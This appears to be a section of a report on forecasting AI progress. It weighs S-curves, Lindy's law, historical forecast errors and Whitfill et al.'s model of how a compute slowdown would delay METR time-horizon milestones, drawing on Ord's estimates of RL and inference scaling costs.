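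A faster successor was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, though its air launch kept it out of the official record. But few people had a reason to pay for a crewed aircraft that fast. Cost matters as much in AI, since a new method that is too expensive to use would leave the trend as flat as if there were no new method.

### What larger samples show

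Computing and airspeed are famous cases, and famous cases make a poor sample. A LessWrong review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* raises the complaint that he "cherry-picked his examples" and left out the many technologies that broke his law. The same objection applies to the 49 machines on his chart, which he chose because they were famous. Studies that collect technologies more systematically show a less tidy pattern.

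The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005) tested whether technologies follow S-curves, using performance data on 14 technologies in four markets, including computer monitors and printers. They found no evidence of a single S-curve. Performance stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, and the largest jumps tended to follow the longest flat periods. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed, whereas in the textbook picture, a new technology starts below the old one and overtakes it once.

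Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 yearly observations. They held out the latest five years of data for each technology and tested how well several models predicted them. These included an exponential, three kinds of S-curve and a new model called Step And Wait, in which performance stays constant for a while and then jumps. Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional models. Moore's law, generalized to mean steady exponential growth, didn't hold for every technology, even within a single market.

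These results make a plateau in a single technology weak evidence that it has reached its ceiling. They also weaken the claim that steady exponential growth is normal. Some of the irregularity may come from the timing of product releases. Sood and colleagues counted only products on sale, and production problems, regulation or agreements with competitors can lead a manufacturer to delay a better product.

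According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), which comes from another research tradition, performance improves exponentially over the long term. S-curves, it reports, fit only short stretches of the history, and later data contradict them. One of its examples is Rebecca Henderson's study of optical lithography, the use of light to print circuits on chips, in which an apparent flattening didn't last.

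Sood and colleagues track one technology at a time, such as the liquid-crystal display, while the researchers who find exponentials track a whole field and keep only the data points that broke its record. A field's record can grow smoothly while each technology in it advances in jumps and stalls, as expected under the envelope argument. But there are few long-term measurements of fields that die out, so these data probably overstate how often a successor technology arrives.

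In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues analysed the longest such series. They tracked record performance in storage per unit of volume, bandwidth and calculations per second, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six series began in the nineteenth century, and each spanned several technologies. Storage, for instance, ran from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks.

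They tested the exponential against a family of curves that can grow either faster or slower than one:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is the date, and α and β set the level and speed. When λ is zero the curve is an exponential, and when λ is negative the doubling time shrinks. The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant for all six measures, so growth had sped up across a century of changing methods.

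The result is good evidence that a succession of methods can sustain growth for a very long time, but much weaker evidence about the future. Nagy and colleagues give three reasons. First, a curve with negative λ reaches infinity on a definite date, which is physically impossible, so if this curve is right, the trend must break before then. Second, other shapes fit the data about as well, including two exponentials joined at a single bend, which scored better on five of the six measures after a penalty for extra parameters. Third, the curves lie close together over the past but "diverge wildly" when extended. The data also come from a collection published in 2006, so they largely predate the effects of the stall in clock speeds.

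Forecasts over shorter periods are more accurate. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared forecasting rules using cost and production data for 62 technologies. A rule that assumed steady exponential improvement predicted later costs nearly as well as one based on cumulative production, and errors grew with the length of the forecast.

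### Modis's criticism of Kurzweil

Theodore Modis, the forecaster who defends logistic fits, doesn't deny that new methods replace old ones. He has argued that a series of small S-curves adds up to a larger one, which also levels off. He applied this argument to Kurzweil's forecast of runaway technological change in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and the chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012).

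Kurzweil placed the present near the "knee" of the exponential, where growth becomes explosive. Modis replied that the only sensible meaning of a knee is the point where an S-curve starts to fall visibly below the matching exponential, and that only about tenfold growth remains after it. In the logistic example with a ceiling of 1,000, the S-curve was 9% below the exponential when the quantity reached 91, which left an elevenfold rise to the ceiling.

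The calculation is correct, but the argument is circular. A pure exponential has no knee, because it looks the same at every point if one rescales the axis. Saying that the world is at the knee in Modis's sense therefore assumes that technology is on an S-curve and has already begun to leave the exponential.

Modis also offered evidence that important trends were slowing, some of which turned out to be wrong. He thought the number of internet users had stopped growing for the time being, but it has more than doubled since 2012. His prediction about the overall pace of change was better. He calculated that if major milestones kept arriving exponentially faster, 2025 alone would contain more of them than the entire twentieth century, and by any ordinary count it didn't. This is strong evidence against Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress itself grows exponentially, but it doesn't affect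 forecasts that need only a steady exponential in computing or AI for a few more years.

### AI's successive methods

Pretraining was the main source of gains from GPT-1 to GPT-4. According to Ord, each generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last, and in late 2024 this scaling "stalled out". By then, OpenAI's o1 had introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning. In this second stage of training, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This training also teaches the model to use a much longer chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Developers could then improve results by using more compute for inference, the process of running the model to get an answer.

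Long-running agents extend this further. They are models that work in a loop, using tools and checking the results, sometimes for hours. They use the same training methods as reasoning models, so they are less clearly a new paradigm than a way to use far more inference compute on one task. Ord estimates that over about seven years, the models in METR's trend grew 4,000-fold in parameters and the tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold.

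The switch to reasoning models has so far kept progress going. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since the first ones appeared. But AI has completed only one clear change of method since large language models arrived, or two if agents count separately, while Kurzweil's chart shows four. Researchers also knew about the successor method, reinforcement learning, long before they needed it. A system that used it beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, eight years before o1.

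### How much more the newer methods cost

Ord accepts that new methods kept the scaling era going but argues that they are worse at turning compute into ability, which would make the next part of the envelope less steep. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares the two charts that OpenAI published with o1, one for reinforcement learning (RL) and one for inference. Both plot accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against compute on a log scale, but the RL line is half as steep. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. A later chart, which combines training data for o1 and o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

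In the middle of the range, then, ten times more inference adds about 30 points and ten times more RL adds about 15. If I is an increase in inference compute and R is the increase in RL compute that brings the same gain, then

R = I²

Ten times more RL training improves performance about as much as 3.2 times more inference. Ord combines this with estimates that 100 times more pretraining is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference. By these figures, a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times more RL compute.

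RL was nevertheless good value at first because developers started with so little of it. The table sets the cost of pretraining at 1 and uses Ord's starting figures.

| RL compute, compared with pretraining | Total training compute | Increase caused by the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

By Ord's conversion, each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain as making pretraining about 2.2 times larger. Up to the third row, RL achieves that gain with less compute. The next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the one after that by 9.2. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind, and that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

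Based on the table, pretraining might also become attractive again. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with 2.2 times the compute needs only about 1.5 times as much text, so a developer that had used up the easy gains from RL would have reason to return to pretraining. If so, some of the stall in pretraining was the kind Christensen described, in which companies spend their money on the more promising option before they exhaust the old one.

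The conversion rates are rough because Ord read the slopes from a few charts of results on one kind of mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the original two. He found, though, that comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5 fit the same pattern. But each line on the charts describes a fixed method. If better methods cut the RL compute needed for a given result threefold a year, the rate in older estimates for pretraining, developers would get the equivalent of a tenfold increase in RL compute about every two years without using more chips.

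### Gains from thinking longer

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (also October 2025), tried to separate the gains from RL from the gains from longer reasoning. He assumed that Anthropic built its reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each test, he plotted the reasoning model's accuracy against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far the older model fell below that line at its own token count. This gap is the gain from RL when both models use the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from letting the new model write up to 30 times as much.

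| Test | Gain from RL at equal cost | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Developers pay for training once, however many people use the model, but they pay for longer reasoning with every answer. If most progress comes from longer reasoning, each new ability becomes much more expensive to offer widely.

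The percentages don't mean that RL mattered little, since Ord credits it with teaching the model to use the longer chains productively. The two gains depend on each other, so any division between them is partly arbitrary. The evidence also comes from only one pair of models, made by one company. Ord says it matters more what another tenfold increase in RL would do for a model that already reasons, but the public data don't show this.

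The extra cost per answer also falls over time. Ord has estimated elsewhere that the computing cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, after about two and a half years, an answer 30 times as long would cost no more than the short one originally did.

### The hourly cost of agents

If agents' costs rise faster than their capabilities, METR's time horizons could keep rising while practical use falls behind. Ord tested this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a METR chart of performance against cost. He calculated an hourly cost by dividing what an agent costs on a task at its 50% time horizon by the hours the task takes a person. For comparison, METR's human engineers cost about $120 an hour.

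Each agent is cheap on short tasks and expensive near its limit. Grok 4 cost about $0.40 an hour at its cheapest point and $13 where its performance began to level off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time. If failed attempts are worthless, each hour of successful work cost about $700, nearly six times the human rate.

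Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that the METR trend depends partly on unsustainable spending. His caution is justified because the correlation was weak, the chart covered few models, he didn't plot cost against release date, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models may have been too high.

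*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a reply from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that longer tasks also cost more when people do them. An agent that spends twice as much to finish a task twice as long is as competitive with a person as before. AI would come closer to being uneconomic only if its cost rose as a fraction of the human cost, and the post's author suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't involve such a rise.

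Redwood Research's argument is a good answer to anyone who cites the growing total cost of agents, but Ord's measure already accounts for that growth because he divides cost by task length. Redwood and Ord disagree about the facts, and neither has enough data. Redwood illustrates its case with invented numbers, and Ord's trend comes from a handful of curves. A reader of the Redwood post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do.

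### What happened in 2026

Ord thought developers could still increase RL tenfold before it matched pretraining and tenfold again after that, and he predicted appreciable slowing only from 2027. Steady progress in 2026, including a rise to 167 on Epoch AI's index, is therefore consistent with his forecast. It does count against the strongest claim in his October essay, that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, unless nearly all the later gains came from spending more on each answer.

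The cost of matching o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles fell more than 5,000-fold within about eighteen months, so higher spending on each answer can't explain the progress on them.

Other evidence from 2026 fits Ord's account better. Demand for AI output grew faster than the capacity to supply it, and rental prices for chips rose by about 30%, as one would expect if the newest methods use a lot of compute per customer. RL also works best where a computer can check the answer. In METR's November tests, models kept improving on such tasks and did worse on work that depends on judgment. Progress on benchmarks may therefore be a poorer guide to progress elsewhere than it was when pretraining produced most of the gains.

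### Successors that come late or go unnoticed

A new AI method has not always been ready when an old one stalled. Expert systems, programs that applied thousands of hand-written rules, attracted heavy investment in the 1980s. Their market collapsed at the end of that decade, and no approach drew comparable money until AlexNet revived neural networks in 2012. Research continued and computers became steadily faster during the gap, but a company that had planned on uninterrupted progress would have waited more than twenty years. A gap today would probably be shorter, since developers spend far more on finding new methods than anyone did in 1990.

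Critics can also miss a new method that is about to appear. In 2023, Hartmann argued for an early limit on the grounds that the supply of human text was decisive, and o1 appeared the following year. By contrast, three months before o1 came out, Aschenbrenner listed self-play and reinforcement learning among the ways laboratories might get around the data limit.

Defenders of extrapolation can't rely indefinitely on past cases of new methods replacing old ones. Prices and compute figures can be used to check a critic's claim that pretraining and RL are both becoming expensive. A defender who answers that an unknown method will replace them has only the past record as evidence, and that record includes trends that stalled, such as processor clock speeds and aircraft speeds after the SR-71. The reply is much stronger when the successor already exists and is improving quickly, as the jet engine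 was in 1939, even if it still performs worse than the method it will replace.

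## How long a trend of unknown cause can be expected to last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander derives a probability from the past record of AI progress. He writes that the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand what drives it, as when an epidemiologist forecasts an outbreak from how fast the disease spreads, how likely people are to recover and how many can still catch it. So anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level should offer a model of its inputs and explain where it differs from the models forecasters already use. Alexander thinks a critic without a model is treating AI as a black box and should accept a default forecast.

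By default, he applies Lindy's law, under which a process of unknown cause will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the scaling era from 2019, so the trend was seven years old in 2026 and should last roughly seven more. On this basis, he estimates a 22% chance that it will end within two years.

### The 22% and the date the trend began

Suppose a trend has lasted t₀ years. Under Lindy's law, the chance that it lasts at least s years more is

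t₀ / (t₀ + s)

For AI, t₀ is 7 and s is 2, so the chance that the trend lasts is 7/9, or 78%. Alexander illustrates the formula with a geyser. If a sign says that it last erupted ten minutes ago, and a passer-by knows nothing else about geysers, the formula gives an 86% chance of another eruption within the hour. If the sign says 100,000 years ago, the chance is close to zero.

The formula gives a trend an even chance of doubling its present age, so a seven-year-old trend has a median of seven years remaining. Alexander also writes that a process lasts that long "on average", which would normally refer to the mean. Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) shows that the mean and median remaining life can't both always equal the present age. If the median equals the present age, a few trends last so long that the mean is infinite. For the mean to equal the present age, the chance of lasting must be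 the square of the chance the formula gives. A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, nearly twice Alexander's figure.

The starting date matters even more.

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Even chance of lasting until | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 14 years | 2040 | 13% | 26% |
| 2017 (the Transformer) | 9 years | 2035 | 18% | 36% |
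| 2019 (Alexander's choice) | 7 years | 2033 | 22% | 42% |
| 2024 (reasoning models) | 2 years | 2028 | 50% | 71% |

Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary date. His follow-up essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists several landmarks that could serve instead, including modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. He gives a rule for choosing among them in his first essay, where he says the time until a trend "changes shape" should match the time since its last change. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising faster in 2024, so by that rule the starting date is 2024 and the chance of another change within two years is 50%. But a change of shape can be a speed-up, as it was in 2024, so this isn't the chance that progress will flatten.

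The choice of start date also limits defenders of extrapolation. Someone who forecasts from the recent four-month doubling of METR's time horizons is extending a trend about two years old, and can't cite the longer record of deep learning to support the forecast.

### Gott's Copernican argument

The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named Lindy's law in 1982, after an anecdote about predicting the length of comedians' careers. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in a different way. On a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, he predicted that it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, and Gott (1993) published the method in *Nature*.

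Gott assumes that an observer arrives at no special moment in a thing's life. He calls this a Copernican principle, after the idea that humans occupy no special place in the universe. If every moment is equally likely, there is an even chance that the observer has arrived in the middle half of the lifespan. At the start of that middle half, the time remaining is three times the time past, and at the end it is a third of the time past. For the Wall, that gives 24 years and 8/3 years. By the same reasoning, the chance that the future lasts at least Y times as long as the past is

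1 / (1 + Y)

Two more years for a seven-year-old trend makes Y equal to 2/7, and the chance is again 7/9.

Gott tested the method on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% range. Of the 313 world leaders in power when the paper appeared, 94% also fell within their ranges, assuming none of them would rule past the age of 100. But the ranges are very wide, from 1/39 of a thing's present age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old AI trend, the range is another nine weeks to 273 years.

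Ord gives a derivation that suits technology better, because it doesn't need an observer who arrives at random. Suppose a trend runs the same risk of ending every year, but nobody knows how large that risk is. Each year the trend survives lowers the estimate of that risk, though the risk itself stays the same. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a version of this in 1814 by imagining an urn that holds an unknown mixture of black and white balls. If every mixture is equally likely at first, and the first n draws are all white, the chance of black on the next draw is 1/(n + 2). A trend that has survived seven years then has an 11% chance of ending in the next year and a 20% chance of ending within two, close to Alexander's figure.

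### The objection that ages come with time scales

The physicist Carlton Caves has argued since 2000 that Gott's method can't predict anything. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives. But that is true only of a thing picked without regard to its age. Once the age is known, the prediction depends on how long things of that kind usually last. If Π(T) is the share of them that last at least T years, the chance that one aged t₀ lasts s years more is

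Π(t₀ + s) / Π(t₀)

This matches Gott's formula only if Π(T) is proportional to 1/T, which means that no lifespan is typical.

To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs from people in his university department in 1999. For each of the six dogs older than ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it wouldn't live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves reports that he would have won every bet. He makes a similar point with the Chicago Cubs, who in 2008 had gone 99 years without winning baseball's World Series. Gott's rule gave an even chance of another 99 years without a title. If each of the 30 teams had an equal chance of winning every year, the chance of that was 3.5%.

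The two sides disagree less than the bet suggests. Caves calls Gott's rule the best available when nobody can identify a time scale. Bradley Monton, who had discussed the argument with Sherri Roush in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), added a note in 2005 saying he now thought Gott was mostly right "in the absence of other information". So whether Lindy's law should be applied to an AI trend depends on how much else we know about how long the trend will last.

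### Known limits on AI's inputs

Alexander concedes that forecasters know some things about AI. They know how data centres work and what they cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around data limits, or why the scaling laws hold. They can estimate dates for the parts they understand. Training runs are on course to reach their most efficient length around 2027, and if AI spending keeps growing 70% a year, it would reach 5% of world output around the start of 2030.

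Those dates matter because, in Ord's derivation, Lindy's law can still hold if the risk of a trend ending grows slowly, but not if it grows exponentially, as a person's risk of dying does in later life. Compute growth may face an exponentially growing risk. If AI spending grows 70% a year, its share of world output rises about 1.6-fold a year. If the risk that the spending trend breaks is proportional to that share, the risk also rises 1.6-fold a year. The table compares the chance of a break under Lindy's law with the chance under this growing risk, using two invented starting levels of 1% and 5% a year.

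| Years ahead | Lindy's law, trend dated from 2019 | Risk starts at 1% a year | Risk starts at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 3% | 15% |
| 5 | 42% | 19% | 65% |
| 10 | 59% | 92% | Over 99% |

Under either assumption, Lindy's law is too pessimistic about the next two years of spending and much too optimistic about the next ten. A critic can therefore reject it as the default for compute without predicting that the trend will bend early.

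Lindy's law is a more suitable default where nobody has a model of the trend, as with the arrival of new training methods. Even there, it gives only modest support to defenders of extrapolation. If a forecast needs the trend since 2019 to hold for five more years, the law puts the chance of that at 58%, and it doesn't indicate whether five more years would be enough to reach superintelligence.

### How far past trends could have been extended

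Another way to set a default is to test forecasts against past data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered whatever cost data they could find, covering 66 technologies from transistors to beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each possible past date, they measured the average yearly change over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

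They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the steady yearly change and nₜ is that year's random shock, whose usual size is K. Each shock shifts the starting point for all later years, so errors build up even if the forecaster knows μ exactly. If the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, the average squared error τ years ahead, in units of K², is

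[(m − 1) / (m − 3)] · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term inside the brackets comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the slope, and it shrinks with more data. For transistors, μ was −0.50, so costs fell about 39% a year, and K was 0.24. The next table applies the formula to a forecaster with 16 years of data.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in transistor cost | Typical error, either way | Error in years of progress |
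|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.8 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.3 |
| 10 | 148-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.1 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 5.6-fold | 3.5 |

Farmer and Lafond observed squared errors about twice as large as this simple formula implies, because good years and bad years tend to come in runs. That raises the typical ten-year error for transistors to a factor of about four, or nearly three years of progress. The formula matched the errors well across almost all of the 20 years once they adjusted it for these runs.

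These results are more favorable to extrapolation than Lindy's law is. Alexander's calculation gives the chance that a trend has changed at all, whether its slope shifted slightly or it stopped. Farmer and Lafond measured forecast errors, which reflect how much the changes mattered. Some of their technologies broke from their trends, and the errors include those breaks, but the breaks were not big or frequent enough to make the forecasts useless.

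Two things limit what the study implies for AI. First, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that hadn't clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop, so the study's forecast errors understate the risk that a trend will stall. Second, progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, though the bias was too small to distinguish from chance up to 11 years ahead.

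Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. In a straight-line fit, the usual shock was roughly three-quarters of a year's progress, and for DNA sequencing, the fastest case, it was about a full year's progress. If AI's trends are as noisy as the fit implies, a five-year forecast based on 16 years of data would typically be off by nearly three years of progress in either direction. A forecast of superintelligence in 2030 could then easily be off by a few years even if the underlying trend never changed.

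### Early bends and late ones

The International Energy Agency's solar power forecasts were too low for 15 years running, repeating the same error. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that each one assumed yearly additions had just peaked and would now level off or fall slightly. The United Nations' birth-rate projections also showed declines levelling off too early, but they may now be right about South Korea. Alexander thinks the rate there may have flattened in 2025, though Colombia's and Chile's were still falling.

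Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions about training compute. In 2018, OpenAI researchers reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year. The trend broke almost immediately. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a forum post, reports less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion.

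Part of the error may have been in the original measurement. A later analysis of 118 systems, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, put the doubling time at 5.7 months, or about 4.3-fold growth a year. It found a doubling time of 10 months for a separate group of very large models that appeared from about 2016. Lindy's law wouldn't have helped in 2018 either. It would have given a six-year-old trend an even chance of lasting until 2024 and only a 14% chance of ending within a year. One unlikely outcome doesn't refute a probability, but this case shows that six years of steady exponential growth can be weak evidence that a trend will continue.

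Lohn and Musser (2022) made the opposite mistake four years later in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They extended OpenAI's trend, compared the cost of the largest training run with US GDP, and calculated that the trend would become unsustainable before the end of the decade, even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years. Other obstacles they named were the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors, and they wrote that a slowdown "may have already begun". They expected developers to shift partly from increasing compute to improving algorithms and hardware and building specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

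They were right that 11.5-fold growth couldn't last, but developers didn't turn away from compute. In March 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) found that training compute was still doubling every six months, or every seven for the largest models. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) found that developers were also spending rapidly increasing amounts on it. Compute growth had slowed but was still exponential, and it has continued at about fourfold a year since.

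CSET's method still works on the slower trend, but it gives a later date. If a training run cost $50 million in 2024 and the cost doubled every eight months, it would pass the output of the American economy, about $30 trillion, in about 13 years. This method gives the latest possible date for a bend, and the actual bend can come much earlier. In 2018 the bend came almost at once, when a training run still cost far less than the economy's output.

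These cases are not a random sample. Alexander chose his to discredit people who predict a slowdown too early, and someone who wanted to discredit people who extrapolate too far could list OpenAI's trend, processor clock speeds and the airspeed record. The fifteen solar forecasts also came from one agency that kept using similar assumptions, so they are closer to one mistake than to fifteen. The cases do show that people make both errors, and that a long, steady trend can end soon after someone publishes it.

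To learn which error is more common, someone would have to collect and score every forecast made about a set of trends before the outcomes were known, including the unremarkable ones. Farmer and Lafond came closest to this, but they tested a mechanical rule that always extends the trend. Their results can't show how often people were right when they overrode such a rule because they expected a limit.

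## How a compute slowdown would move forecast dates

If the growth of AI compute slows towards the end of this decade, some milestones would still arrive on schedule and others would arrive years late. The delay would depend on how closely capability follows compute and how much progress each milestone still needs when the slowdown begins. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated the dates for METR's time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

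### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A, so

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here means the slope on a log plot, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

To find the growth of A, they use the ideas-production equation, in which research gets harder as efficiency improves, with the compute spent on experiments (E) as its only input. If E grows steadily for long enough, efficiency settles into steady growth at λ/β times the rate of E. They also assume that developers split their research compute between training runs and experiments in constant proportions, so C and E both grow as fast as the total. This gives

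growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

If γ and λ/β stay constant, the horizon's exponential growth rate is proportional to that of compute. For example, if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, its exponential rate would halve, and a horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so with the same algorithms, ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. An earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. With those values and compute growing fourfold a year, the formula implies that the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months in METR's original trend. This is some support for the model, although the estimate of λ/β is rough.

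The historical data alone don't show that compute growth drives horizon growth. Any two quantities that grow exponentially have a constant ratio of growth rates, so that ratio doesn't single out compute as the cause. OpenAI's staff, for example, has also grown exponentially, at about 1.6-fold a year. The prediction that slower compute growth would slow horizon growth comes from the model's assumptions, so it needs a separate test.

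### A check on two model families

If the model is right, AI systems that differ only in training compute should fall on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes trained by nearly the same methods. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

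Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all 30 data points and let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (the R²), but the horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little text for its size. To correct for this, they replaced each model's compute with the least compute that would have reached the same prediction error, and the R² rose to 94.9%.

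A curve that allows for diminishing returns to compute fitted even better, at 0.972. The straight line is therefore a reasonable approximation over the four orders of magnitude that Whitfill and colleagues tested, but it may be slightly too optimistic about larger runs. They don't call the evidence decisive, since it covers only two families.

### Why harder milestones slip further

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They projected it to 2030 from OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in September 2025, and assumed it would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. Under those plans, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

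In Whitfill and colleagues' compute slowdown scenario, which they describe as mainly illustrative, AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the old trend implies.

The delay grows with the difficulty of the milestone because harder milestones need more of their progress after the slowdown. If the old trend would reach a milestone in T years, the slowdown begins in B years, and growth then becomes s times slower, the delay is

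(T − B) × (s − 1)

This applies when T is larger than B. Milestones that the old trend would reach before the slowdown don't move at all.

The table shows an invented case. AI starts with a horizon of five hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, and both double every seven months. After two years, compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year. The slope of both horizons on a log plot falls to a quarter of its earlier value, so the doubling time rises to 28 months.

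| Milestone | Years away on the old trend | Years away with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 1.8 | 1.8 | None |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3 years |
| One-week tasks, 80% success | 3.1 | 6.4 | 3 years |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 4.3 | 11.2 | 7 years |
| One-year tasks, 50% success | 5.0 | 14.2 | 9 years |

Each year that a milestone lies beyond the slowdown adds three years to the wait. Requiring higher reliability delays a milestone, just as requiring longer tasks does. This matters for forecasts of automation because, as METR (2026) points out, some tasks are worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

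### What would shorten or lengthen the delay

The biggest assumption is that compute is the only input to algorithmic research. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up research without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only if no such loop begins. When they added human researchers to the equation and assumed staff numbers kept growing as before, halving compute growth lowered horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That is a small change, but the estimate leaves out AI systems doing research, whose numbers could grow much faster than a company's staff.

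The model also leaves out the delay between a compute slowdown and its effect on progress. A reader of a LessWrong post on the subject guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. In the ideas-production equation, with experimental compute held constant, halving takes 1/(βg) years, where g is the starting growth rate. If efficiency had been improving threefold a year, that is about 11 months for β = 1 and 3.6 years for β = 0.25. The guess is therefore plausible, but the data don't determine β precisely. With a lag like this, any milestone due soon after the slowdown would be delayed less than the model implies.

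If returns to compute diminish, the delays get longer. When Whitfill and colleagues used the best-fitting curve, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. They regard their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish.

The assumption that horizons grew at a constant rate has held up less well, because the doubling time since 2024 has been about four months. If horizons doubled every four months until the slowdown in the example, AI would reach month-long tasks at 50% success before compute growth slowed, and the slowdown would delay month-long tasks at 80% success by 1.4 years instead of seven.

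The recent four-month doubling time may not continue even without a compute slowdown. The LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* forecasts month-long tasks by the end of 2027 if the doubling time is four months, and by the end of 2029 if it is seven. A commenter suggested that the faster pace came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in its use of compute. This catch-up can happen only once, so it would move the older trend forward by less than a year.

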